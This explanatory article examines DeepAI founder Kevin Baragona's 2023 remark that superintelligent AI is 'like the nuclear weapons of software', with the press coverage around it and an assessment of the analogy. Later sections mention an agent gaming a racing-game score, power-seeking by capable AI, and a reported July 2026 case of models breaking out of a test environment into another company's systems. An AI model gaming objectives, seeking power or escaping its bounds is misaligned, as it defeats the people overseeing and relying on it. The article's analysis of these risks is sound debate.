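# Kevin Baragona's 2023 comparison of superintelligent AI to nuclear weapons

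## Kevin Baragona, DeepAI and the AI risk debate of spring 2023

In late March 2023 Kevin Baragona, the founder of a small artificial intelligence company called DeepAI, told the Daily Mail that "AI superintelligence is like the nuclear weapons of software". He repeated the phrase to The Sun about two months later. Newcomers to the subject will most likely find it in newspaper coverage from that spring, when a large group of technologists and academics signed a public call to slow AI down. Baragona, who ran an AI company himself, also signed, and his remarks were short enough to quote in headlines.

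Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most mental tasks. IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* makes roughly the same distinction, describing a superintelligence as a system that would "vastly exceed" any human at any task. Journalists in 2023 used the term AGI more loosely. Perrigo (2023), in the TIME news report *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, described AGI as intelligence "that surpasses human cognitive ability", which is close to the definition of superintelligence.

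An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, for example if people survived but permanently lost control of their affairs to machines.

### Baragona and his company

Baragona is a software engineer. A DeepAI press release, which California Newswire carried in April 2023, credits him with more than a decade of experience in engineering and product development. According to Fox News, he started DeepAI in 2016 because he saw what the technology might become. It began as a portal for AI news, the design magazine Creative Bloq reported in *"Please stop me," says AI art generator founder*, an interview from shortly after he signed the letter.

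(The founding year wobbles a little. It is 2017 in HostingAdvice's *How a Personal Project Turned Into Accessible Text, Image, and Video AI*, a 2024 interview, and also in the jobs directory Employbl.)

The company directory Employbl lists a co-founder, Peter Griggs, and a staff of five to ten in San Francisco. Its entry also describes an early product named Zendo, a program that anyone could supposedly teach a new visual task in minutes, and an eventual aim of building a "more generally intelligent agent". Such directories tend to reprint whatever companies send them, so these details are weak evidence, though they are consistent with everything else about the firm.

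By spring 2023, DeepAI was a website with about 30 generators. A visitor could type a description and get a picture, alter a photo by describing the change, or talk to chatbots with different personalities, including a "drunk friend" and a motivational coach. The basic version was free and needed no account. For $4.99 a month, a subscriber got 500 images, private generation and developer access to the same tools from their own programs.

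Baragona told Creative Bloq that DeepAI had used open-source data sets to fine-tune, or further train, its own models. DeepAI's site also hosted Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. Creative Bloq's reporter thought DeepAI's own image generator was "nowhere near as powerful" as the leading ones.

DeepAI is a different company from Google DeepMind, the laboratory under Demis Hassabis that builds some of the world's most capable AI systems. DeepAI was not training frontier models, the most advanced that anyone can build. In its first years it had worked on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. HostingAdvice reports that the team then switched to smaller models because good large ones cost too much to produce. Baragona therefore had some first-hand knowledge of the technology, but the superintelligence he talked about was something other companies might build.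 He did not claim much authority as an insider, telling Fox News, "I wouldn't say that insiders are any better prepared."

DeepAI's claim to be the first company to offer an online text-to-image generator rests on its own word. DeepAI made the claim without qualification in a press release, and Fox News repeated it as fact in nearly the same words. Baragona was more careful in 2024: "As far as we know, we were the first text-to-image service".

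### A change of mind

DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, did not worry about the dangers of AI for most of the company's existence. He recalled in iTnews' *DeepAI founder on the risks of artificial intelligence* that AI had been a "weird little thing in the corner" that nobody outside the technology business cared about. "I wasn't worried about AI at all until a year ago," he told Creative Bloq, and he attributed the change to "exponential progress".

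A year earlier was about spring 2022, well before ChatGPT, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator far stronger than DeepAI's. Baragona did not name the system that changed his mind, so the connection is a guess, but he sold computer-generated images and almost certainly knew about DALL-E 2. He described his change of position to The Sun as leaving "Team Accelerate", apparently his name for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He has also called himself a "doomer", slang for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe.

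Baragona stayed in the AI business. He told Creative Bloq, "Someone should stop the AI industry," and in the same interview called DeepAI "my only livelihood". The press release advertising a tenfold rise in users over the past year went out within weeks of his remark about nuclear weapons. He also still liked the products, arguing that Google had made information very cheap and that AI would do the same for creativity, so the world would get a lot more of it.

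Baragona told Fox News that he was "a little bit conflicted," which seems fair. A person can consistently think that image generators are fun and that superintelligence might be deadly, but Baragona also worried about the kind of tools he was selling. He told Creative Bloq that people would soon be unable to tell real from fake on the internet, and that he did not know what to do about it.

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

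Baragona gave his interviews during a busy period of roughly six months for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Microsoft then announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and Google, fearing for its search business, declared a "code red". In mid-March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most powerful AI system available to the public.

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter" for short. The letter is dated 22 March, but the press reported it on 29 March. Its signers asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key players, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

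The signers wanted the labs to use the pause to write shared safety rules, overseen by independent auditors, that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted governments to introduce dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

They were not asking for a halt to all AI work. The organisers repeated this in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which exempted products already on the market and most research. Baragona was asking for restraint from companies far larger than DeepAI, which had nothing on the scale of GPT-4 and could have carried on as before.

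Perrigo counted more than 1,000 names on the first list, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Emad Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. Baragona, who founded a site that hosted Stable Diffusion, was on the list too.

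At least four Google employees signed, three of them from DeepMind, but no one from OpenAI did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was briefly listed as a signatory, and TIME could not confirm that every signature was genuine. The number of signatures later reached 31,810.

The letter contains no nuclear comparison. Its examples of dangerous technologies on which society had "hit pause" all come from biology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new abilities. Baragona's comparison had many precedents elsewhere.

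### Nuclear comparisons before and after Baragona

Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014. By early 2023, people were also quoting a claim that roughly a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. The Sun mistakenly credited the finding to Stanford University, probably because Stanford's annual AI Index reprinted it in April 2023. The finding came from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), a survey by eleven researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins University.

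Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. They restricted the results to people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They asked respondents whether they agreed that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly lead, within this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to take a side.

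Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed. So the figure in circulation was accurate. It is also easy to read too much into it:

- The survey had 327 eligible respondents, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Allowing for those who took no side, 36% works out at somewhere between 90 and 120 people.
- They were not a cross-section of the field. Some 58% lived in the United States, against 35% of the members of its professional association, and more than a third had heard about the survey through Twitter.
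- They were judging whether such a catastrophe was plausible, which is a long way short of calling it likely. Nothing in the item mentions superintelligence, and a respondent could have been thinking of quite ordinary software in charge of something important.

The item also drew many complaints from respondents. Some objected that AI systems do not make decisions, since people choose the training data, the design and the uses. Others found "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude from this second complaint that 36% understates how many researchers were seriously concerned about AI. That is reasonable for concern in general, but the figure newspapers wanted was the number of researchers who expected harm on a nuclear scale, and the complaint does not raise that number.

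Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among respondents from underrepresented minorities (53%). All of these figures come from one research field, some months before ChatGPT was released. People were already citing the result in public arguments before Baragona spoke. dw2's blog post *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (2023), published on 23 February, opened with the 36% figure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on making AGI safe since 2001, invoked nuclear war much more harshly in a TIME essay published on 29 March, the day the press reported the pause letter. The essay explained why he had refused to sign. He wrote that a six-month pause was far too little because the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments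 or militaries, and wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

Yudkowsky argued that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to stop the training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He replied two days later that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target was a nuclear power that might retaliate, and he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

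Yudkowsky compared superintelligence to an opponent, not a bomb. His images were an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed and the 21st century at war with the 11th. He used nuclear war as a measure of how bad things could get and as a risk he considered worth running. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page nevertheless illustrates the essay with an animated mushroom cloud.

The best-known pairing of AI with nuclear war is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence now usually called the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May 2023, around the time of Baragona's interview with The Sun. Its signers called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signers on the first day.

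This time the heads of the leading labs signed too: Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern machine learning. Some other signatories had dealt with nuclear weapons, such as Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The statement they signed ranks priorities and does not claim that AI works or spreads like a weapon. The publicity went a little further. The headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune's report described the two threats as "on par". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, drew a closer parallel in the press release, though more with nuclear scientists than with the bomb. He said AI researchers needed to have the kind of conversations that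 nuclear scientists had before anyone had built an atomic weapon. He added that countries had managed to cooperate on reducing the risk of nuclear war, and that AI would take the same level of effort.

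## What Baragona said, and to whom

Baragona made his first nuclear remark within days of the pause letter and his second around the time of the extinction statement. He talked to several other outlets that spring and summer but mostly did not bring up nuclear weapons. At least seven articles from those months quote him on AI and its risks. He also explained the comparison in an interview with Unite.AI, a website about the AI industry.

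### When he said it

Baragona's Daily Mail remark dates from 30 or 31 March 2023. Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, a Fortune article of 30 March, described the pause letter as published "yesterday", with more than 1,200 signatures already. Baragona's remark followed within days, before the end of March.

Creative Bloq did not date its interview, but it seems to be from April, because the reporter called the letter "recent" and thought the appeal had "fallen on deaf ears so far".

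Baragona's next statements appeared close together, around the start of June. *Who is watching you?* (Eberhart, 2023), a Fox News article about facial recognition, quoted him on 30 May. The Sun's article appeared within a few days of that, though its exact date is uncertain. A longer Fox News interview followed on 3 June. The iTnews interview probably dates from the same period, since Baragona mentioned the "congressional hearings" then under way. The best known of these was on 16 May, when Sam Altman testified to a Senate panel.

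BrainBox's *AI doomerism*, a newsletter post with no date or named author, is the hardest one to assign a date to. Kolawole Samuel Adebayo, a technology journalist, probably wrote it, since The Next Web lists BrainBox as his newsletter. The post quotes Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, complaining that people now "even call it literal 'extinction'". He was presumably reacting to the extinction statement of 30 May. The post also discusses an essay that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 6 June, and it still uses the name Twitter, which Elon Musk dropped in late July. June or July is a reasonable guess.

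(The post's count of signatures on the pause letter ought to help, but doesn't. It gives 33,003, which is more than the Future of Life Institute shows on its own page.)

The BrainBox interview took place three weeks before the post, so Baragona could have called himself a doomer as early as mid-May, before The Sun printed anything. Because he may not have made his statements in the order they were published, the publication dates alone don't show that his views hardened over the summer.

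| Date (2023) | Outlet | Baragona's words | What the outlet added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 31 March | Daily Mail | "AI superintelligence is like the nuclear weapons of software" | The setting: coverage of the pause letter |
| Probably April | Creative Bloq | "Someone should stop the AI industry" | The headline quotation "Please stop me" |
| 30 May | Eberhart, for Fox News | "very concerned about the perils of AI" | "Ease and precision" in the headline, a law firm's phrase |
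| About the start of June | The Sun | "This is the nuclear weapons of software"; "a battle between AI and humanity" | "Nuclear arms race" in the headline; "has become the nuclear weapon of software" in a caption |
| 3 June | Fox News | "too powerful and too disruptive"; "Pandora's Box has been opened" | The words "for humanity" after the first quotation |
| Probably late May or June | iTnews | "a little scary"; "really good for all of our lives most likely" | A summary of his worries about jobs |
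| June or July, from an interview three weeks earlier | BrainBox | "I consider myself an AI doomer"; "quite likely to be a natural threat to humanity" | The term "existential risks", and a list of allies including Eliezer Yudkowsky |

### Superintelligence, or the AI of 2023?

Baragona's two nuclear quotations are worded similarly but refer to different things. He told the Daily Mail that "AI superintelligence is like the nuclear weapons of software". Nobody had built a superintelligence in March 2023, so he was talking about a future system, and "like" makes the sentence an analogy. He told The Sun, "This is the nuclear weapons of software." By "this" he meant AI that companies were already releasing, and he left out "like".

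Taken literally, the second version is a much bigger claim, because it covers the AI already on the market that spring. That included GPT-4, but also DeepAI's picture generators and its "drunk friend" chatbot. It is hard to believe that Baragona thought his own company, which sold a $4.99 subscription, was offering anything comparable to nuclear weapons.

The Daily Mail version also fits better with what he said elsewhere. He told Creative Bloq that AI would become "smarter than us". In the Fox News interview, within a few days of The Sun's article, he said AI was "as good as humans in a whole bunch of areas", then corrected himself, saying it was at least getting there fast. That describes something closer to AGI than to superintelligence. Fox News's reporter called the creation of computers smarter than humans a "prospect", the last of three risks that Baragona outlined, after social disruption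 and job losses. He also told BrainBox that the technology was "likely to be smarter than humans", so he evidently thought it wasn't smarter yet.

My best guess would be loose talk, if a guess is wanted.

In conversation, "this" can easily refer to where a technology is heading as well as to a newly released product. Baragona may instead have grown more alarmed between March and June, but his interviews with Fox News and iTnews from about the same time are, if anything, milder. The Daily Mail wording is safer to quote as his view.

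### Headlines and captions

The Sun's editors went further than Baragona had. One of them captioned a picture with the claim that AI "has become the nuclear weapon of software", which presents the comparison as something that has already happened. The newspaper also chose the headline's phrase "nuclear arms race", which describes a contest between those who build the weapons, such as rival companies or governments. Baragona's own phrase in the article was "a battle between AI and humanity", which instead makes AI one of the combatants.

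Creative Bloq's headline quoted Baragona as saying "Please stop me", but the article contains no such sentence. The closest is "Someone should stop the AI industry". Calling for someone to restrain an industry is different from begging to be restrained oneself, though the headline is fair enough as a joke, since he was part of that industry. The article's line that he can't sleep at night has a better basis, because he called AI "pretty scary" and said, "This is what keeps me up at night."

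The Fox News reporter opened by writing that AI could prove "too powerful and too disruptive" for humanity, but the words "for humanity" were the reporter's addition. Baragona said only that AI "may be too powerful and too disruptive". The article then turns to journalism, law and fine art, all of which he thought AI was affecting at once. His specific example of harm was that people might no longer be able to trust what they see online. He had told Creative Bloq much the same about products that people love: "it's almost too good, it's too disruptive". "Disruptive" is a common word in the technology business, and he may have meant little more by it than upheaval at work and on the internet.

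A reader of Eberhart could easily credit Baragona with the phrase "ease and precision", which comes from a blog post by C.A. Goldberg, a New York law firm that represents victims of crime. Baragona himself said that a stalker with a photograph of a stranger could use online services to find other pictures of that person and perhaps a name. For enough money, the stalker might also learn where the person had been and "even predict where they'll go". He also worried about governments and police using AI "in secrecy".

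These dangers come from people using software that already existed in 2023, and they don't require anything close to a superintelligence. Baragona described them on the record, without mentioning nuclear weapons, in an article published the same day as the extinction statement.

### "Existential threat"

Baragona does not call AI an "existential threat" in any of these interviews, though he may well have believed it was one. The Unite.AI interviewer used the phrase in a question, and Baragona answered without repeating it.

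BrainBox's writer similarly counted Baragona among thousands of experts who believe that AI poses "existential risks". The term was common in the press at the time. Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) summarised the extinction statement as a warning of "an existential threat to humanity", although the statement's single sentence doesn't use the word "existential" either. That paraphrase was accurate, since extinction is the clearest existential threat, but applying the term to what Baragona said takes more interpretation.

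His closest statement is the one he made to BrainBox. He said that the future is "very hard to predict", but that people were creating a technology "likely to take over our society", and that an exponential technology smarter than people is "quite likely to be a natural threat to humanity". He ended with "I fully agree with that."

That last sentence suggests he was responding to an idea the interviewer had just raised. BrainBox printed his answer without the question, just after Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", with a line about others who share Yudkowsky's pessimism. Readers will probably think Baragona was agreeing with Yudkowsky, and he might have been, but his answer doesn't mention everyone dying.

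The wording is also ambiguous. "Take over our society" could mean that machines seize control, or that they end up everywhere, as smartphones did. "Natural threat" is an odd phrase. He probably meant that anything smarter than people is dangerous by nature, which would fit his remarks elsewhere about chimpanzees, but it could also be a slip of the tongue or a transcription error.

### An AI doomer with high hopes

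About three minutes into the conversation, Baragona told BrainBox, "I consider myself an AI doomer." This is the only label attached to him in 2023 that he chose himself, and it is good evidence that a newspaper did not invent his fear of advanced AI.

It is weaker evidence of exactly what he feared. BrainBox grouped him with Yudkowsky, Musk, Steve Wozniak and Geoffrey Hinton, who disagreed about how bad things were and what to do. Yudkowsky, for example, had refused to sign the pause letter that Musk, Wozniak and Baragona signed. "Doomer" also covers a wide range of confidence, and some people use it half-jokingly.

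Baragona sounded much more cheerful in other interviews from about the same time. He told iTnews that AI was "a little scary" and "not a toy anymore", and that he worried about jobs because programmers, artists, writers and people in finance were feeling the effects simultaneously. But he also thought an economic boom was "almost guaranteed", and that AI was going to be "really good for all of our lives most likely". He told Eberhart that he was "a strong believer in the power of AI", and that technological leaps have tended to make life much better.

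Within a couple of months, Baragona said both that AI would most likely be good for everyone and that AI smarter than people was quite likely to be a threat to humanity. These statements are consistent if the first is about the tools of the next few years and the second is about superintelligence. He didn't make that distinction himself, though, and his answers may just have been more pessimistic when the questions were.

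His comparisons were also mixed. He likened AI to the internet and smartphones in both the iTnews and Fox News interviews. In the Fox News interview, he also spoke of Pandora's box and a "tidal wave even for insiders". Opening Pandora's box, which released evils into the world in Greek myth, resembles inventing nuclear weapons in that neither can be undone. But Baragona hedged, saying only that "in many ways, it seems like" the box was open.

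Baragona did not give a probability of catastrophe in any of these interviews. The closest he came was "quite likely", but he applied that phrase to AI being a threat, not to the threat coming true, so it can't be used to estimate one. A person can be 90% sure that something is dangerous and still think it will probably do no great harm. His words support the moderate claim that people will probably build AI smarter than themselves and that such AI would quite likely endanger humanity. They don't support the claim that the AI of 2023 was already a weapon, or that he expected human extinction.

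## What the comparison claims, and how well it holds

Baragona explained the comparison most directly to Unite.AI. He said that the likeness "stems from the ongoing competition and race" over AI, and that nobody knows how to control something smarter than humans.

He gave the newspapers somewhat different reasons. In The Sun's *AI scientists are developing a 'digital brain' that will surpass humans*, he followed the nuclear remark with "I mean that's how powerful it is". In the Daily Mail's *The sprint to perfect AI is the 21st century's nuclear arms race*, he went on to describe a war between chimpanzees and humans. So the one phrase covers three separate claims:

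- Superintelligent AI would be as destructive as nuclear weapons.
- Rivals are driven to build it, even though all of them would be safer if nobody did.
- Its makers could lose control of it.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of destructive power and of a dangerous race, but they are an odd example for the claim about control, because they have no intelligence they could use to escape it.

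### Destructive power

The United States showed what nuclear weapons can do when it dropped two of them on Japanese cities in 1945. No AI system has caused destruction on that scale, so the claim about destructive power is a forecast. To support it, Baragona would need to explain how software would kill people, and he didn't do that for either newspaper.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They describe how AI could hack power grids and water systems, help terrorists design and spread a pathogen, and find the hidden submarines that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They consider superintelligence more than a new weapon, because it would speed up the invention of all later weapons.

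That last point seems right, and it makes the danger much harder to measure than a bomb's. A superintelligence would be dangerous because of what it could invent, hack or talk people into, and much of that would still depend on laboratories, factories and people. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on virology tests, but scoring well on a test is far from producing a working pathogen. Their own example of a terrorist group with limited expertise, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and injured more than 5,000, a horrifying toll but far smaller than Hiroshima's.

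The worst case could still be worse than a nuclear weapon, because an explosion happens once and an intelligent adversary can keep trying. "As destructive as nuclear weapons" is therefore a reasonable description of what superintelligence might do, though there is far less evidence for this than for what nuclear weapons can do.

Baragona weakened his case by also defending the comparison on the basis of job losses, which are not an existential threat. He had mixed existential harm and unemployment in his Fox News interview as well. Mass unemployment could be miserable, but many inventions have put people out of work without being compared to nuclear weapons.

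It also isn't certain that the jobs would disappear. In a June 2023 essay on his firm's website, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the fear of job losses the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. He argues that when machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which somebody has to make. That argument has held up well for past machines, but it depends on people staying better or cheaper than machines at something, which is hardest to count on with superintelligence.

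### The race

Baragona was thinking of both companies and countries. When the Daily Mail pointed out that Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not signed the pause letter, he said he could only speculate, then suggested that "they're signing the checks to expedite AI's progress". He told The Sun that ending the race would take an agreement among leading experts, including those in China. "That's not going to happen," he said, "we're trapped in a highly competitive mindset."

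A small game with invented numbers shows how a trap like that can work. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If only one builds it, the builder gains 4 points and the other loses 4. If both build it, neither gets an edge. Each project also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which both sides lose 20 points, so each side loses an average of 2 points per project.

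| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: 2 |
| **A builds** | A: 2, B: −6 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back, so A builds. If B builds, A gets −4 by building and −6 by holding back, so A still builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and get −4, when they could have had 0 by both holding back.

More generally, call the advantage *a*, the loss from a disaster *L* and the chance that a project causes one *p*. If the rival holds back, building is better when *a* − *pL* > 0. If the rival builds, building is better when −2*pL* > −*a* − *pL*. Both conditions simplify to *p* < *a*/*L*, which here is 4/20, or 20%. Each side therefore builds if the risk is below 20% and holds back if it is above 20%, regardless of what the other does.

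(The game counts two disasters as twice as bad as one. That makes little difference with these numbers, but humanity can only go extinct once.)

This somewhat weakens Baragona's explanation. If the disaster is extinction, *L* should be enormous. If it is 4,000 instead of 20, nobody should build unless the risk is below 0.1%. Rivals who shared his fears about control would mostly stop voluntarily. The race continues only if rivals think the risk is tiny or that losing to the other side would be nearly as bad as the disaster.

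Both seem quite possible. Baragona suggested to the Daily Mail that Microsoft and Google might not want to change course over "unsubstantiated fears". Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about governments. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and the calculated risk was lower.

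Superintelligence and nuclear weapons also differ in who bears the danger. A government that built nuclear weapons mostly endangered other countries, at least until those countries built their own. If Baragona is right about control, a superintelligence would endanger its builder immediately. That would give each side a selfish reason for restraint that the nuclear powers lacked.

The competitive pressure is real. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that experts think no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less cautious rivals.

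*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. It finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a term for AI competition as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and that many prefer "technology race". They do accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. This is a fair correction to the Daily Mail's headline, but it doesn't affect Baragona's point about incentives, because the game described above works just as well if the prize is a market.

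In one of the models Hatz describes, by Stafford and colleagues, spending on safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear rivals have avoided nuclear war partly through mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which any nuclear attack would bring one in return. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival bidding for dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage would deter the rival from trying.

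They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the resulting AI is disappointing. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the building, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They have little faith in a voluntary halt, because armies want the same abilities that are supposed to trigger it.

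In the game, sabotage reduces the expected reward for building alone. Suppose B holds back but tries to wreck A's project, and A loses 1 point if B succeeds. A still gets 2 points if the sabotage fails, so building stops being worthwhile once the sabotage has more than a two-thirds chance of success.

MAIM differs from MAD in that it is meant to stop states from finishing the weapon, rather than from using one they already have. Each state therefore has to know how far its rival has got, and both have to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend inspections, clear warnings about escalation and data centres far from cities. They also say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, which seems too strong, because deterrence requires governments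 not only to be able to sabotage data centres but also to have rivals who expect them to do it.

Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, is much more pessimistic about the same situation. A country about to reach AGI may be vulnerable only until it gets there, so a frightened rival has a reason to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to keep everyone cautious. They and Zweibelson disagree partly about whether sabotage short of war would be enough, which nobody has tested.

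### Chimpanzees and humans

Baragona based his argument about control on an analogy, telling the Daily Mail that AI against humanity is "almost akin to a war between chimps and humans". Humans win such a war because they are far smarter and have better technology. If people are in the chimps' position, he argued, AI will either destroy them or leave them "enslaved to it".

With the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

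1. In a war between humans and chimpanzees, the humans win because they are much smarter.
2. The much smarter side generally wins a war.
3. Superintelligent AI would be much smarter than humans.
4. AI and humans would be at war.
5. Therefore AI would destroy or enslave humans.

Step 3 is true by definition. Step 2 is plausible when the gap is large enough, but it leaves out that people design AI systems, test them and decide whether to switch them on. Chimpanzees never had that advantage over humans. Step 4 is the weak one, and Baragona assumed it without argument.

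Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals fight because billions of years of evolution prepared them to compete for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you," he writes. His reason is that AI isn't alive, and he thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster is.

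A system can pursue an objective without being alive. A chess program plays to win even though it has no feelings about winning. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that systems trained by trial and error already string actions together into complex plans and beat people at many games. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals, since they want AI that can do whole jobs. Andreessen can't use "controlled by people" as a premise, because the two sides disagree about whether people will control AI.

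The objectives may also differ from the ones the makers wanted. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), describes a program that was told to score points in a racing game and drove in circles to exploit a glitch instead of finishing the race. His guest, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that companies grow modern AI rather than craft it. Engineers understand the training process but not what comes out of it, and they can't find and delete a line of code responsible for bad behaviour. In 2023, Baragona similarly compared AI development to "growing a digital brain".

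None of this amounts to war, since a program that drives in circles is merely annoying. Goldstein adds the usual argument that more capable systems might be worse: almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, so AIs with very different goals could all compete with people for them. Much of the disagreement between people like Baragona and people like Andreessen is about how strong that tendency would be in practice.

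Andreessen also asks, reasonably, what evidence would prove the pessimists wrong. Soares's answer, which is only partly reassuring, is that helpful behaviour from today's AI is weak evidence, because we'd see it whether the AI had the right goals or only goals that happened to match them during training. The informative cases are the odd ones, where AI does something nobody wanted. Nolan reports a serious real example from July 2026, when OpenAI models pursued an objective far outside their intended limits, breaking out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

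Baragona's argument is stronger without the claim about war. People have driven chimpanzees out of much of their habitat without going to war with them, mostly because they wanted the land for something else. Soares similarly expects humans to die "as a side effect". Goldstein studies war between AI and humans of roughly equal power, where both sides have reason to bargain because fighting would hurt them both. He says such models don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when people step on anthills. Baragona was describing such a gap, so "war" is probably the wrong word. "Enslaved" is doubtful too, since it is hard to see what work a superintelligence would need from us for long.

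### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear weapon does not act by itself. Baragona conceded this to Unite.AI when he said that AI can harm its creators "in unexpected ways". Nuclear weapons don't make plans, though accidents with them can hurt their owners.

Zweibelson bases his argument on this difference. "Nuclear weapons do as they are told," he writes, while AGI could change its purpose or turn on its operators in ways they might not notice. He concludes that conventional strategic frameworks, including those developed for nuclear weapons, cannot contain AGI. Deterrence works on leaders who want to survive and have cities to lose, but an AI might have no cities or territory, a problem Goldstein also raises.

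Zweibelson treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, and he is much too confident about what either would do. Some of his scenarios, such as a war that people lose without realising it has happened, would be almost impossible to check. But his central argument is sound, and it poses a problem for Baragona's comparison. A superintelligence that people control resembles a weapon, and nuclear strategy offers some guidance on deterring its owners, but one that escapes their control resembles an enemy. The nuclear comparison therefore fits less well the more seriously one takes the chimpanzee comparison.

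The two technologies also spread differently. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes, while AI models spread easily once a developer releases the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Released models are harder for inspectors to track than uranium, because nobody can count the copies of a file that anyone can download.

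The contrast is weaker for training than for copying, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with licences, inspections and records of where each chip is. This could help limit who builds the next system, but it can't recall a model that is already public. Another limit, which Hatz reports from work by Sastry and colleagues, is that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive.

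AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons. Nuclear technology can produce electricity, but warheads don't, whereas the same AI model can help one person design a drug and another design a poison. Baragona's own customers were making pictures. Strict limits on AI could therefore deprive citizens of much that they want, while restrictions on nuclear weapons deprive them of almost nothing.

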